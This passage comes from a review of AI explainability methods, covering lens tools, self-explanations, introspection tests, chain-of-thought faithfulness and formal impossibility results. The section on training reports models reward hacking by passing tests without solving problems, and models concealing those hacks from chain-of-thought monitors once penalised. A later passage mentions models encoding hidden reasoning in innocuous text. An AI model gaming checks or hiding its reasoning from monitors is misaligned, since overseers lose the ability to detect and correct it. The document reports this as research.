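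Another problem is the number of neurons an explanation would have to cover. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within the same 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion weights, needs about 286,000. At one line per neuron and 40 lines per page, explaining a single token would take about 7,000 pages, even if every line were correct. inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched a group of neurons that is active on every token in the model they tested. Counting that group, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

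These figures are consistent with the circuit of a hundred neurons, which only has to control one grammatical choice, not reproduce everything the model predicts. They also help explain why experts drew such different conclusions from Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes objections from Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. Hilton's number is no more precise than Cammarata's, but researchers could label 90% of a machine's parts and still understand very little of what those parts do together.

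### Turning activity into words

Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's contribution with the Jacobian lens, so their results depend partly on how good that lens is. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An older tool, the logit lens, applies a model's last step, which turns activity into scores for each possible next token, to the activity of an earlier layer. This gives gibberish in many early layers because they represent information differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens first translates the activity. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

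J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The derivative measures how a small change in the activity at token t would alter the final layer's activity at that token or a later one, t′. E is an average over token positions and a thousand prompts. To read the activity h_ℓ, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W_U converts them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are those that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it answered with only the count. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness".

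A readable list could still be as misleading as a good-looking saliency map, so the researchers tested it by changing the model's internal activity. In a swap, they measured how strongly the activity pointed along the directions for two words, then exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. If "France" in the list is the model's intermediate step, swapping it for another country should change the capital, currency and continent the model gives. Anthropic reports that these representations affect the model's performance on such tasks, and that the model uses the same representation of France for all three questions. In another test, the researchers suppressed all the directions that the lens reads. Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but struggled with more complex reasoning.

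That second test also shows how much the lens misses, since fluent writing and simple recall evidently rely on other activity. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version can name only concepts that fit in a single token. The averaging is another limit, though a deliberate one, because it isolates what the activity generally makes the model more likely to say and discards how the model uses a concept in a particular prompt. The word "debt" might top the list for two loan applicants even if debt counted against only one of them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant inside models but cautions that it is easy to read too much into results that researchers analyse after the fact.

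In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published a revision, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They found that some token positions add a lot of noise to the average. Their version sorts each layer's activity into clusters, computes a separate J for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also changes how the derivatives are computed and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present the work as preliminary. The filter calls for some caution because removing odd words makes a list look better even if the remaining words are wrong. mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, describes a family of these lenses and points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing them.

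Other tools use a separate language model trained to describe activity in whole sentences, so their output isn't limited to one token. Demand for tools that read activity directly is growing, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). But a fluent description is harder to check than a ranked list, and the describing model can add facts from its own training. Given activity from the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", the describing model might mention Paris because the first model had already retrieved the answer, or because the describing model identified the tower and added the city itself. To find out which, someone would have to locate the supposed representation of Paris in the first model, change it to Rome and see whether that model's answer changes.

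## Models explaining themselves in words

Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer ask the chatbot, and it replies with a fluent explanation. Unlike a score or a circuit, that explanation covers a whole decision in ordinary language, but its fluency is not evidence that it is faithful to how the model produced the answer.

### Before the answer or after it

If a user asks for the reasons after getting an answer, the explanation cannot have affected that answer.

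A model writes a chain of thought before its answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) writes this as c ∼ M(· | x) followed by ŷ ∼ M(· | x, c), where the model M draws the reasoning c given the question x, then draws the answer ŷ given both. Changing a line of c can change ŷ, so the reasoning can be part of the computation that produces the answer.

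Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the answer may not depend on that reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changed. According to Young, the effect varied substantially from task to task. If a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

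Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point about prompts that ask for an answer and an explanation together, and cites evidence that such requests affect accuracy. If a bank normally uses a language model without asking for reasons, and adds "explain your decision" only when an applicant complains, the model may reach a different decision and explain that one instead of the original.

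### Sarkar's argument

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's explanation of its own output has no special connection to that output. When a user asks for an explanation, the model generates it by running the same next-token procedure again. LIME and SHAP at least derive their scores from the model's behaviour, whereas the requested explanation is text that fits the request. Sarkar concludes that the explanation cannot reflect how the model produced the output if the model lacks that information when it writes the explanation. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe.

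His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real. It replied that it was, and that legal databases such as Westlaw listed the case. The lawyer took this as confirmation, but the answer came from the same source as the invented case and was no more reliable.

The weak point in the argument is the premise about access. When a transformer writes its explanation E, attention gives it access to the words of the question and answer, and also to numbers the model computed at those tokens, some of which helped produce the output O. The model can't read its own weights this way, but it can access part of the earlier computation. It may still not use that information to write accurate explanations, since training on human text mostly teaches a model to write the explanations that people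 would write.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs include a case where a model's explanation did not match its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. In the graph, one path estimated the sum at about 92, and another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit had to be 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

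The model's explanation may differ from its method because it learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, but learned to add by whatever means made its predictions accurate. The graph covers only part of the computation, so it doesn't rule out something like carrying elsewhere in the model. But it does show a working method that the model left out of its description.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies to this kind of criticism that people don't report their neural activity either. They explain a remark by giving a justification in terms of its content, and language models do the same. Sarkar himself notes that ordinary human explanations rarely mention neurology and still work well. This reply is fair for checking a sum, since carrying the 1 is a correct method and confirms that the answer is 95. It doesn't help a loan applicant who wants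 to know whether their postcode contributed to the model's refusal, because the model could produce a sound justification for refusing them whether or not it did.

### Reports of planted thoughts

To test whether a model can report its internal states, researchers need to know what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic solved this by planting them:

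1. Record the model's activity on text that involves a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and subtract its activity on comparable text without the concept. The difference is a direction that stands for the concept.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activity, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add the direction to the activity while the model answers.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought and identifies it correctly.

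When researchers injected the capital-letters direction, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before writing anything else about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection by rereading its own text. At the best layer and strength, it succeeded about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported a thought when nothing had been injected.

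Another experiment bears more directly on Sarkar's argument. The researchers asked a model what word a sentence about a crooked painting brought to mind, and inserted the unrelated word "bread" into its reply. When they asked whether it had meant to write that, the model usually called it an accident. When they repeated the test but injected the direction for "bread" into the model's activity at earlier tokens, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The text was identical in both versions, so the model's report must have drawn on that earlier activity.

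This refutes the claim that a model's account of its own output cannot reflect how that output was produced. But it gives little support to relying on such accounts, because the model also invented a reason for a word the researchers had chosen. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) repeated the injection test on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, and got the same 20% success rate. Performance collapsed when the researchers reworded the question or offered a choice of concepts. The model could still classify the strength of an injection into four levels with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It seems to have detected an injection's strength more reliably than its meaning.

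*Looking Inward* (2024) tested for self-knowledge by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. The researchers trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, using the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it used information that its past answers didn't contain. It had this advantage on simple tasks, such as predicting a feature of a short answer, but not on more complex ones.

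### Predicting what the model will do next

Most users care more about whether an explanation helps them predict how the model will treat other cases than about introspection. If a model's stated reason for finding no heart disease is that the patient was young, a doctor would expect a different answer for an older patient with the same results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether explanations help with such predictions by having other language models predict a model's behaviour on altered inputs, with and without its explanation.

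Explanations from every model tested improved the predictions. The best models' explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. The result held when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. But some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma about whether to swerve to avoid pedestrians, a model's stated reasons implied that it would not swerve, but it did when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

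Models do less well when they have to name the change that would alter their decision. Mayne, summarising a 2025 paper, reports that they can't reliably produce good counterfactual explanations of their own behaviour. When asked for any change that would flip the decision, they usually gave one much larger than necessary, but when asked for the smallest such change, they usually gave one too small to work. A model that rejected a loan application might tell the applicant that an income of a million would be enough, or wrongly say that an extra hundred would be.

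Larger models are better at part of this task. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten Llama and Qwen models edit a text as little as possible so that their own verdict on it would change. The larger models' edits were substantially more likely to change the verdict. Kalyvas and colleagues still recommend checking each model's reliability, which is as easy here as with any other counterfactual.

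Self-explanations need checking because they tend to sound right. *Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks and found that their explanations largely agreed with human judgement but matched the models' actual reasoning less well.

### Whether an explanation contains enough

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, set a stricter standard, which they call sufficiency. An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the output. To test this, one looks at other inputs that could have had the same explanation and checks whether the model treats them as it treated the original. For an input x and an output y, the condition is roughly

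p(y | x) = E[p(y | x′)]

where the average is over inputs x′ that share the explanation.

The points-based loan model approves everyone with an income of at least 40,000 and refuses anyone who earns less and has a debt above 5,000. Its explanation for a refusal is "your debt was above 5,000". If all the bank's customers earn less than 40,000, this explanation is sufficient, because the model refuses every customer with a debt above 5,000. If some customers with debts above 5,000 earn at least 40,000, it is insufficient, because the model approves them. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a model's output can vary among inputs that share an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another.

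For a loan model, the natural population is the bank's customers. A language model accepts almost any text, so somebody has to choose the population. Nguyen and colleagues let the model choose:

1. Run the model on an input and record its output.
2. Prompt it for an explanation.
3. Give it the explanation and have it write alternative inputs that would fit.
4. Run it on these inputs and compare the outputs with the original one.

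This test favours the model, which is judged only on cases it generated from its own explanation. Even so, the explanations were generally insufficient, and sufficiency correlated only weakly with the model's size or accuracy. A low score could partly reflect poorly written alternatives rather than a poor explanation. However, the method assesses the whole text of an explanation, whereas a planted hint can reveal only the omission the experimenter had in mind.

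These results are compatible with the finding that explanations help people predict a model's behavior. The explanation "Your debt was above 5,000" helps someone guess how the loan model will treat the next applicant, even though it leaves out the income rule.

### Planted hints

The best-known evidence against treating chains of thought as reliable explanations comes from experiments that add a known influence to the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that pushed them towards a particular answer. Some prompts contained worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), and others suggested an answer. This lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 reasoning tasks, and the models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the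 biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

Those models had not been trained to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

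These rates depend heavily on the experiment. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of their hints 59% of the time, while Young measured 74.8% for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, his criterion for an acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have been updated between the two studies. Across the twelve models he tested, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little relation to model size.

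The models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a false reminder of their own earlier answer in 35.5%. But the figure for the professor rises to 97.3% under Young's other classification method, which starts with a keyword search. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" passes the search. The stricter method uses another language model to judge whether the reasoning relies on the hint to reach its answer. Many responses evidently mention the professor's opinion without presenting it as the reason for their answer.

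Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young reads this as systematic suppression. The gap alone doesn't establish that models selectively leave out hints, because final answers are shorter and may omit most of the reasoning anyway, but users miss the information in either case.

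### What an omitted hint proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In the temple-mound question, the professor's remark may have led the model to write about Hohokam maize farming, which may then have led it to choose Hohokam. The written reasoning would then have contributed to the answer but left out what prompted it. Experiments on three small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, support this possibility by showing that hints sometimes changed the answer through written reasoning that didn't mention them.

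As the objection says, the rest of the reasoning can still be relevant when it leaves out a hint, but for many purposes the omission matters most. A teacher who reads the Hohokam answer would try to correct the model's knowledge of archaeology, when the right fix is to remove the professor's remark. The reasoning also gives the facts about maize as reasons for the answer, even though the model chose Mississippian when it had the same facts and no hint.

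### How training can break the link

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model can sometimes get a high score by a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the shortcut appears in the model's reasoning, a developer who reads the reasoning can catch it.

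If a developer penalises any reasoning that mentions a shortcut, a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut, as the developer intends, or by using it without mentioning it. Training favours the second if the shortcut still raises the model's score.

Google gave figures for this effect in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training:

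- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, hacks that the reasoning didn't mention became about four times as common.

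Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, and even after the decline, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks. But OpenAI had found the same pattern in 2025, when it penalised a model for stating an intention to cheat in its reasoning and the model went on cheating without stating it. Google cites its own result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

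A model's reasoning may not mention shortcuts even if training doesn't reward or penalize the reasoning itself. In its 2025 study, Anthropic also trained models in environments with a planted shortcut and rewarded only the outcome. The models learned to use the shortcut on nearly every question, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Each shortcut was a simple cue that pointed to the rewarded answer. The models could use it without working anything out, so the reward did not encourage them to write about it.

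### Tasks that require writing

An imperfect chain of thought can still be very useful. In the same 2025 work, OpenAI used one language model to check another for cheating on programming tasks, and the monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. For this purpose, the reasoning only has to reveal bad behaviour often enough to be worth reading, even if it leaves out some influences on the answer.

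A model's written reasoning should be most revealing when the model couldn't do the task without it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing a token. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 within that limit. For a long proof or a calculation with hundreds of dependent steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and corrupting one is likely to corrupt the answer. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes work by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind that found chains of thought were more faithful when the model needed them for the task.

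Most hint experiments involve choices that take almost no computation. A model can pick the option a professor suggested, for example, without writing about the hint. The low rates at which models acknowledge hints are therefore a poor guide to their reasoning in a difficult proof. They are more relevant to how a model would treat an applicant's postcode, which could also change a decision in a single step.

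Even when a model must write out its reasoning to complete a task, the text may not mean what it appears to mean. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which models learned to encode information in ordinary-looking text, so they could use the text to reason without revealing that reasoning to a reader. A stronger model can also do more of the work before it writes its first token, so it may need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

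## What theory says about explaining complex functions

An experiment can show that one explanation method failed on one model, but a better method might have succeeded. Several groups have tried to prove how much of the failure is unavoidable. Their theorems cover whole classes of models. How much these theorems matter in practice depends on whether real models and users satisfy their assumptions.

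### The same score from opposite models

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues start from a concrete question, because a claim to "understand the model" is too vague to be right or wrong. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower their score. The applicant looks at the attribution for income and answers the question with a rule such as "a positive number means that more income helps".

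For the theorem to apply, the method must meet two of the conditions behind Shapley's rule. Completeness means that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average, and linearity means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both. The baseline must also include inputs outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. Finally, the models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

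To see why these premises cause trouble, suppose a bank's model adds up a separate term for each feature. SHAP then scores income as the applicant's income term minus the average income term over all customers. For an applicant who earns 30,000, the income term is 10 points. Half the customers earn between 25,000 and 35,000, spread evenly, and the term rises by 1 point per thousand in that range, so it averages 10 for them. If it averages −2 for everyone else, the overall average is 4 and income scores 10 − 4 = 6.

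If the slope within the range reverses, so that the term falls by 1 point per thousand, the applicant's 10 points and both averages stay the same, and income still scores 6. But a pay rise of 2,000 takes 2 points from the applicant instead of adding 2. Income's score can also change while the model's behaviour near the applicant stays the same. If the term averages 22 for everyone outside the range, the overall average is 16 and income scores −6.

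Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their premises, any attribution value is compatible with any behaviour near the input. They then consider every rule for turning a score into an answer. A rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering "more income helps" when that is true, and its specificity is its chance of rejecting that answer when it is false, each measured on the least favourable model. They show that

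specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, and always answering "helps" gives 1 and 0. So in the worst case, looking at the attribution is no better than guessing. The same holds for checking whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

The theorem is about worst-case models, which nobody sets out to train, so it doesn't show by itself that these scores mislead people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks on real data, and they report that their result applies there too. This answers the objection well, but they asked about the model's behaviour near one input, while Shapley values measure how the input compares with a whole group.

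Other methods can answer the applicant's question. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, succeeds if the neighbourhood is small enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that running the model on many altered inputs can do better than SHAP and integrated gradients. For example, a bank can check whether another 2,000 of income would help by adding it to the applicant's income and rerunning the model. The theorem therefore limits a popular family of scores rather than post-hoc explanation in general.

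*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on feature rankings that doesn't depend on how complex the model is. Suppose age and length of employment are strongly correlated, and two models fit the data equally well, one relying more on age and the other on length of employment. A ranking that is faithful to each model will put a different feature first for each, so it won't be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked. The core argument takes four lines and has been checked with the proof assistant Lean. The problem arises even for Lasso, a linear method that can give one of two correlated features all the weight and the other none.

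### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask whether someone who has seen an explanation knows anything about the model's other outputs that the prediction alone didn't tell them. Their definition works as follows:

1. Choose a class F of functions that the model could be. This represents what the recipient already knows, for example that the model is a decision tree with at most three levels.
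2. Let F_predict be the functions g in F that give the same output at the explained input, so that g(x₀) = f(x₀).
3. Let F_explain be the functions in F_predict that would also receive the same explanation at x₀.
4. Draw a random sample S of n inputs, and compare the combinations of outputs, or labelings, that the two sets of functions can produce on it.

The explanation is informative if F_explain can produce fewer labelings than F_predict on some samples that have a positive probability of being drawn:

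P(F_explain|_S ⊊ F_predict|_S) > 0

where |_S means that only the outputs on the sample count.

An explanation can be faithful without being informative. "The model refused you because its output was a refusal" is faithful but rules out nothing. Other explanations rule out some functions and are still uninformative. A decision tree's output is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at an income of 30,000 excludes trees with a cut at exactly 30,000. But moving that cut slightly gives a tree that is not excluded and treats everyone in the sample as before, so the recipient has learned nothing about how the model treats other people. For a linear model, by contrast, the gradient and one output determine the whole function.

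Under this definition, an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model's behaviour only in a tiny region, as long as some inputs fall there. Proving that an explanation is uninformative is therefore a much stronger result than proving that it is informative.

### A slope needs a limit on curvature

A model with a single input x illustrates the difference between the two cases. Suppose it approves an applicant when its output is positive and refuses when the output is negative. At one applicant's input, the output is 0.5 and the slope is 1. If the slope stayed the same, lowering x by 1 would change the output to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, a refusal.

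Whether the applicant can rely on this depends on how fast the slope can change. If β is the most it can change per unit of x, the output at a distance t to the left satisfies

|f(x₀ − t) − (0.5 − t)| ≤ βt²/2

With β = 0.1, the output one unit away is −0.5 ± 0.05, so the model certainly refuses. With β = 10, the output is −0.5 ± 5, so the model may or may not refuse. In this example, the slope guarantees a refusal one unit away only if β is below 1. Even when β is 10, the slope guarantees that the output stays positive for about 0.23 units to the left. So an explanation can be informative in the formal sense but useless at the distance the applicant cares about.

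With no limit on β, the slope guarantees nothing at any distance. For example, the function 0.5 + sin(1000(x − x₀))/1000 has a slope of exactly 1 at x₀, but its output is always within 0.001 of 0.5, so this model approves everyone.

Günther and colleagues' general proof uses the same method. It starts with any function that has the right output at x₀. A random sample of other inputs almost certainly misses x₀, leaving a small gap around it. One can bend the function inside that gap to give it the required slope at x₀ without changing its output at any sampled input. Gradients are therefore uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even if the recipient knows a limit on how steep the function can be. They become informative once the recipient also knows a limit on how fast the slope can change.

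An explanation can instead include its own limit on curvature. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as the gradient together with a radius r, a number δ, and a guarantee that within r of the input the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance. A gradient with this guarantee is informative even if the recipient knows no general limit on curvature. However, establishing r and δ takes more than a single run of the model.

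### Trees, rules and nearest counterfactuals

Changing a function in small regions can also fool SHAP, even though SHAP uses the model's outputs for many inputs. An applicant's SHAP scores depend only on the model's overall average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, randomly drawn people almost never share an exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each of these people in a tiny box of their own, give each box any output, and then adjust its outputs in some empty region to restore the average, all without changing the applicant's SHAP scores.

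This argument relies on continuous features, but many application forms have tick boxes and rounded numbers, so applicants often share values. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid, as long as the data can fall in every cell. By this standard, SHAP was informative about the two banks with four kinds of applicant, although it gave both banks the same scores. The researchers call informativeness necessary for a good explanation but "by no means sufficient".

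They prove similar results for counterfactuals and for anchors. An anchor is a rule that the applicant meets, such as "income below 40,000 and debt above 5,000". It is reported with the share of matching cases that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model could be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slope and curvature |
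| SHAP | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | A tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The results for trees of limited depth are weaker than they seem. The proofs use samples large enough to put at least one point in every leaf, and a tree with K levels can have 2ᴷ leaves, which is more than a billion when K is 30. Explanations of such a tree are still informative by the definition, but the proof gives no reason to expect that anyone would notice this with a sample of realistic size.

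The nearest counterfactual, the closest input that would get a different decision, is a useful local explanation even for a complex function. Every closer input gets the same decision as the original, however complicated the model is elsewhere. In the points-based loan model, the bank refused an applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 10,000, but would have approved the same income with a debt of 5,000. If the bank guarantees that this is the nearest approved application, measured as a straight-line distance in money, the applicant knows that earning 3,000 more and owing 3,000 less isn't enough, because that application is only about 4,200 away and the nearest approved one is 5,000 away.

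Practical search methods don't provide this guarantee, and no finite number of test runs can if the model could be any function. Someone who can read the model may be able to do better, for example by measuring the distance to every leaf with the opposite decision in a single decision tree. If the model is very irregular, the nearest counterfactual may also be so close that the guarantee covers almost nobody except the applicant.

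### Real models and what users know about them

The class F describes what the recipient of an explanation can rule out beforehand, not the model itself. A trained model is one particular function, and its developer has all its weights, but an applicant with a refusal letter can rule out very little. The developer may be able to calculate a limit on the model's curvature, but the one-dimensional example shows that a loose limit hardly helps. There is some evidence that smoothness matters for real networks too. Günther and colleagues cite studies of image classifiers in which ordinary models' gradients look like noise, while people can often make sense of the gradients of models trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs.

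The framework also represents users' background knowledge through the choice of F. Someone who knows that a lender uses a three-level tree can learn something from a single counterfactual. But people can assume such knowledge without having it. An applicant told that a debt of 5,000 would have been acceptable will naturally assume that 4,900 would be too. That is true of most sensible lending models, but neither the letter nor the prediction implies it.

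A more serious objection is that the definition counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues prove that most of their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because one can alter a function around a thousand inputs as easily as around one. By the same standard, a model's test results would be uninformative, because a model that gets a thousand test cases right could still get all the others wrong. People trust such tests because the cases are a random sample, so a model that was usually wrong would almost certainly have failed some of them.

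Explanations can support statistical conclusions. If income has a positive gradient for 990 out of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, a small rise in income probably helps most of the others. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their framework for future work. This gap matters more to an engineer, who can generate thousands of explanations, than to an applicant, who has one. The researchers accept that explanations remain useful for debugging and exploring data, and direct their warning at high-stakes uses. They have not extended their proofs from tabular data to text or language models.

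### How long a complete explanation has to be

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result that does cover language models and puts no restriction on the form of the explanation. In return, it applies only to explanations that are completely faithful. Under their definition, a text e_x is a completely faithful explanation of how a model responds to a question x if a fixed program can use it to calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability of every possible answer. For any answer y,

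−log₂ Q(y | x) + L·|e_x| + small terms ≥ C(y | x)

Q(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the answer y given x, so the first term, the log perplexity, measures in bits how improbable the answer is under the model. |e_x| is the explanation's length in characters, and L is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. C(y | x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the answer, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y from x.

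The proof shows how to rebuild the answer from the explanation:

1. Use the explanation to calculate the model's probability for every answer.
2. Use those probabilities to design a code in which likely answers get short codewords. The codeword for y needs about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits.
3. Give a computer the question, the explanation and the codeword. It can now print y.

The explanation and the codeword together form a program for producing y, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. Suzuki and Wang average this bound over questions and their correct answers to get what they call a quadrilemma. If the answers are complex on average and the model predicts them well, a completely faithful explanation must be long, and they argue that nobody can interpret an explanation that is too long.

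For one answer of realistic length, the theorem doesn't force the explanation to be unreadably long. A 300-word answer has about 1,680 characters, using Suzuki and Wang's figure of 4.6 characters per word and adding a space after each word. At 7 bits per character, that is 11,760 bits. A program can always contain the whole answer and print it, so C(y | x) can't be much higher than that. Apart from the small terms, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation longer than the answer. If the answer has a surprisal of 1 bit per character under the model, the requirement drops to at most 10,080 bits, or 1,440 characters, which takes about a minute to read. The real minimum is probably much lower, because ordinary prose is repetitive and a short program can exploit that.

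A completely faithful explanation must be much longer if a long list of questions is treated as a single input. Suppose a model can confidently give the birth dates of a million people born in the same century. Each date carries about 15 bits if all days are equally likely, so the answers contain about 15 million bits that no program could compress much. The explanation has to contain this information too, so most of it would be a table of birth dates, and reading it would take more than a day without stopping. Its length comes from the facts the model has memorised and is little evidence of whether the model's reasoning is hard to explain.

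Suzuki and Wang believe that language is complex enough for their conclusion to hold in practice. Their main evidence is that nobody could generate good text before large models existed. They acknowledge that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity term, so this remains a hypothesis. They prove that the gap between an answer's complexity and its unpredictability can be arbitrarily large, but their example is a world in which the only correct answer is one long, incompressible string. The inequality implies nothing about the length of explanations if one replaces complexity with entropy, the average surprise that even a perfect predictor can't avoid.

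They also point out that a published model's code and weights already form a completely faithful explanation. Even at 4 bits per weight, a small model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits. A person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the whole model would take about seven years. This shows that one complete explanation is too long to read, but a shorter one might still be readable.

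### Short, long and partial explanations

Length is only a stand-in for whether a person can understand an explanation. Suzuki and Wang's argument assumes that an interpretable explanation must be short, but it doesn't require every short explanation to be interpretable. To the objection that a long text may be easy to follow if it is regular, like "01" repeated a million times, they reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent, so if no short explanation exists, no long but regular one does either.

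Their reply doesn't cover reference works. A telephone directory is long and has no short equivalent, but people use it easily because they read only the line they need. The table of birth dates would work the same way. Conversely, a short explanation may be unusable. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a one-page program that takes a million years to compute the model's probabilities would count as a short and completely faithful explanation.

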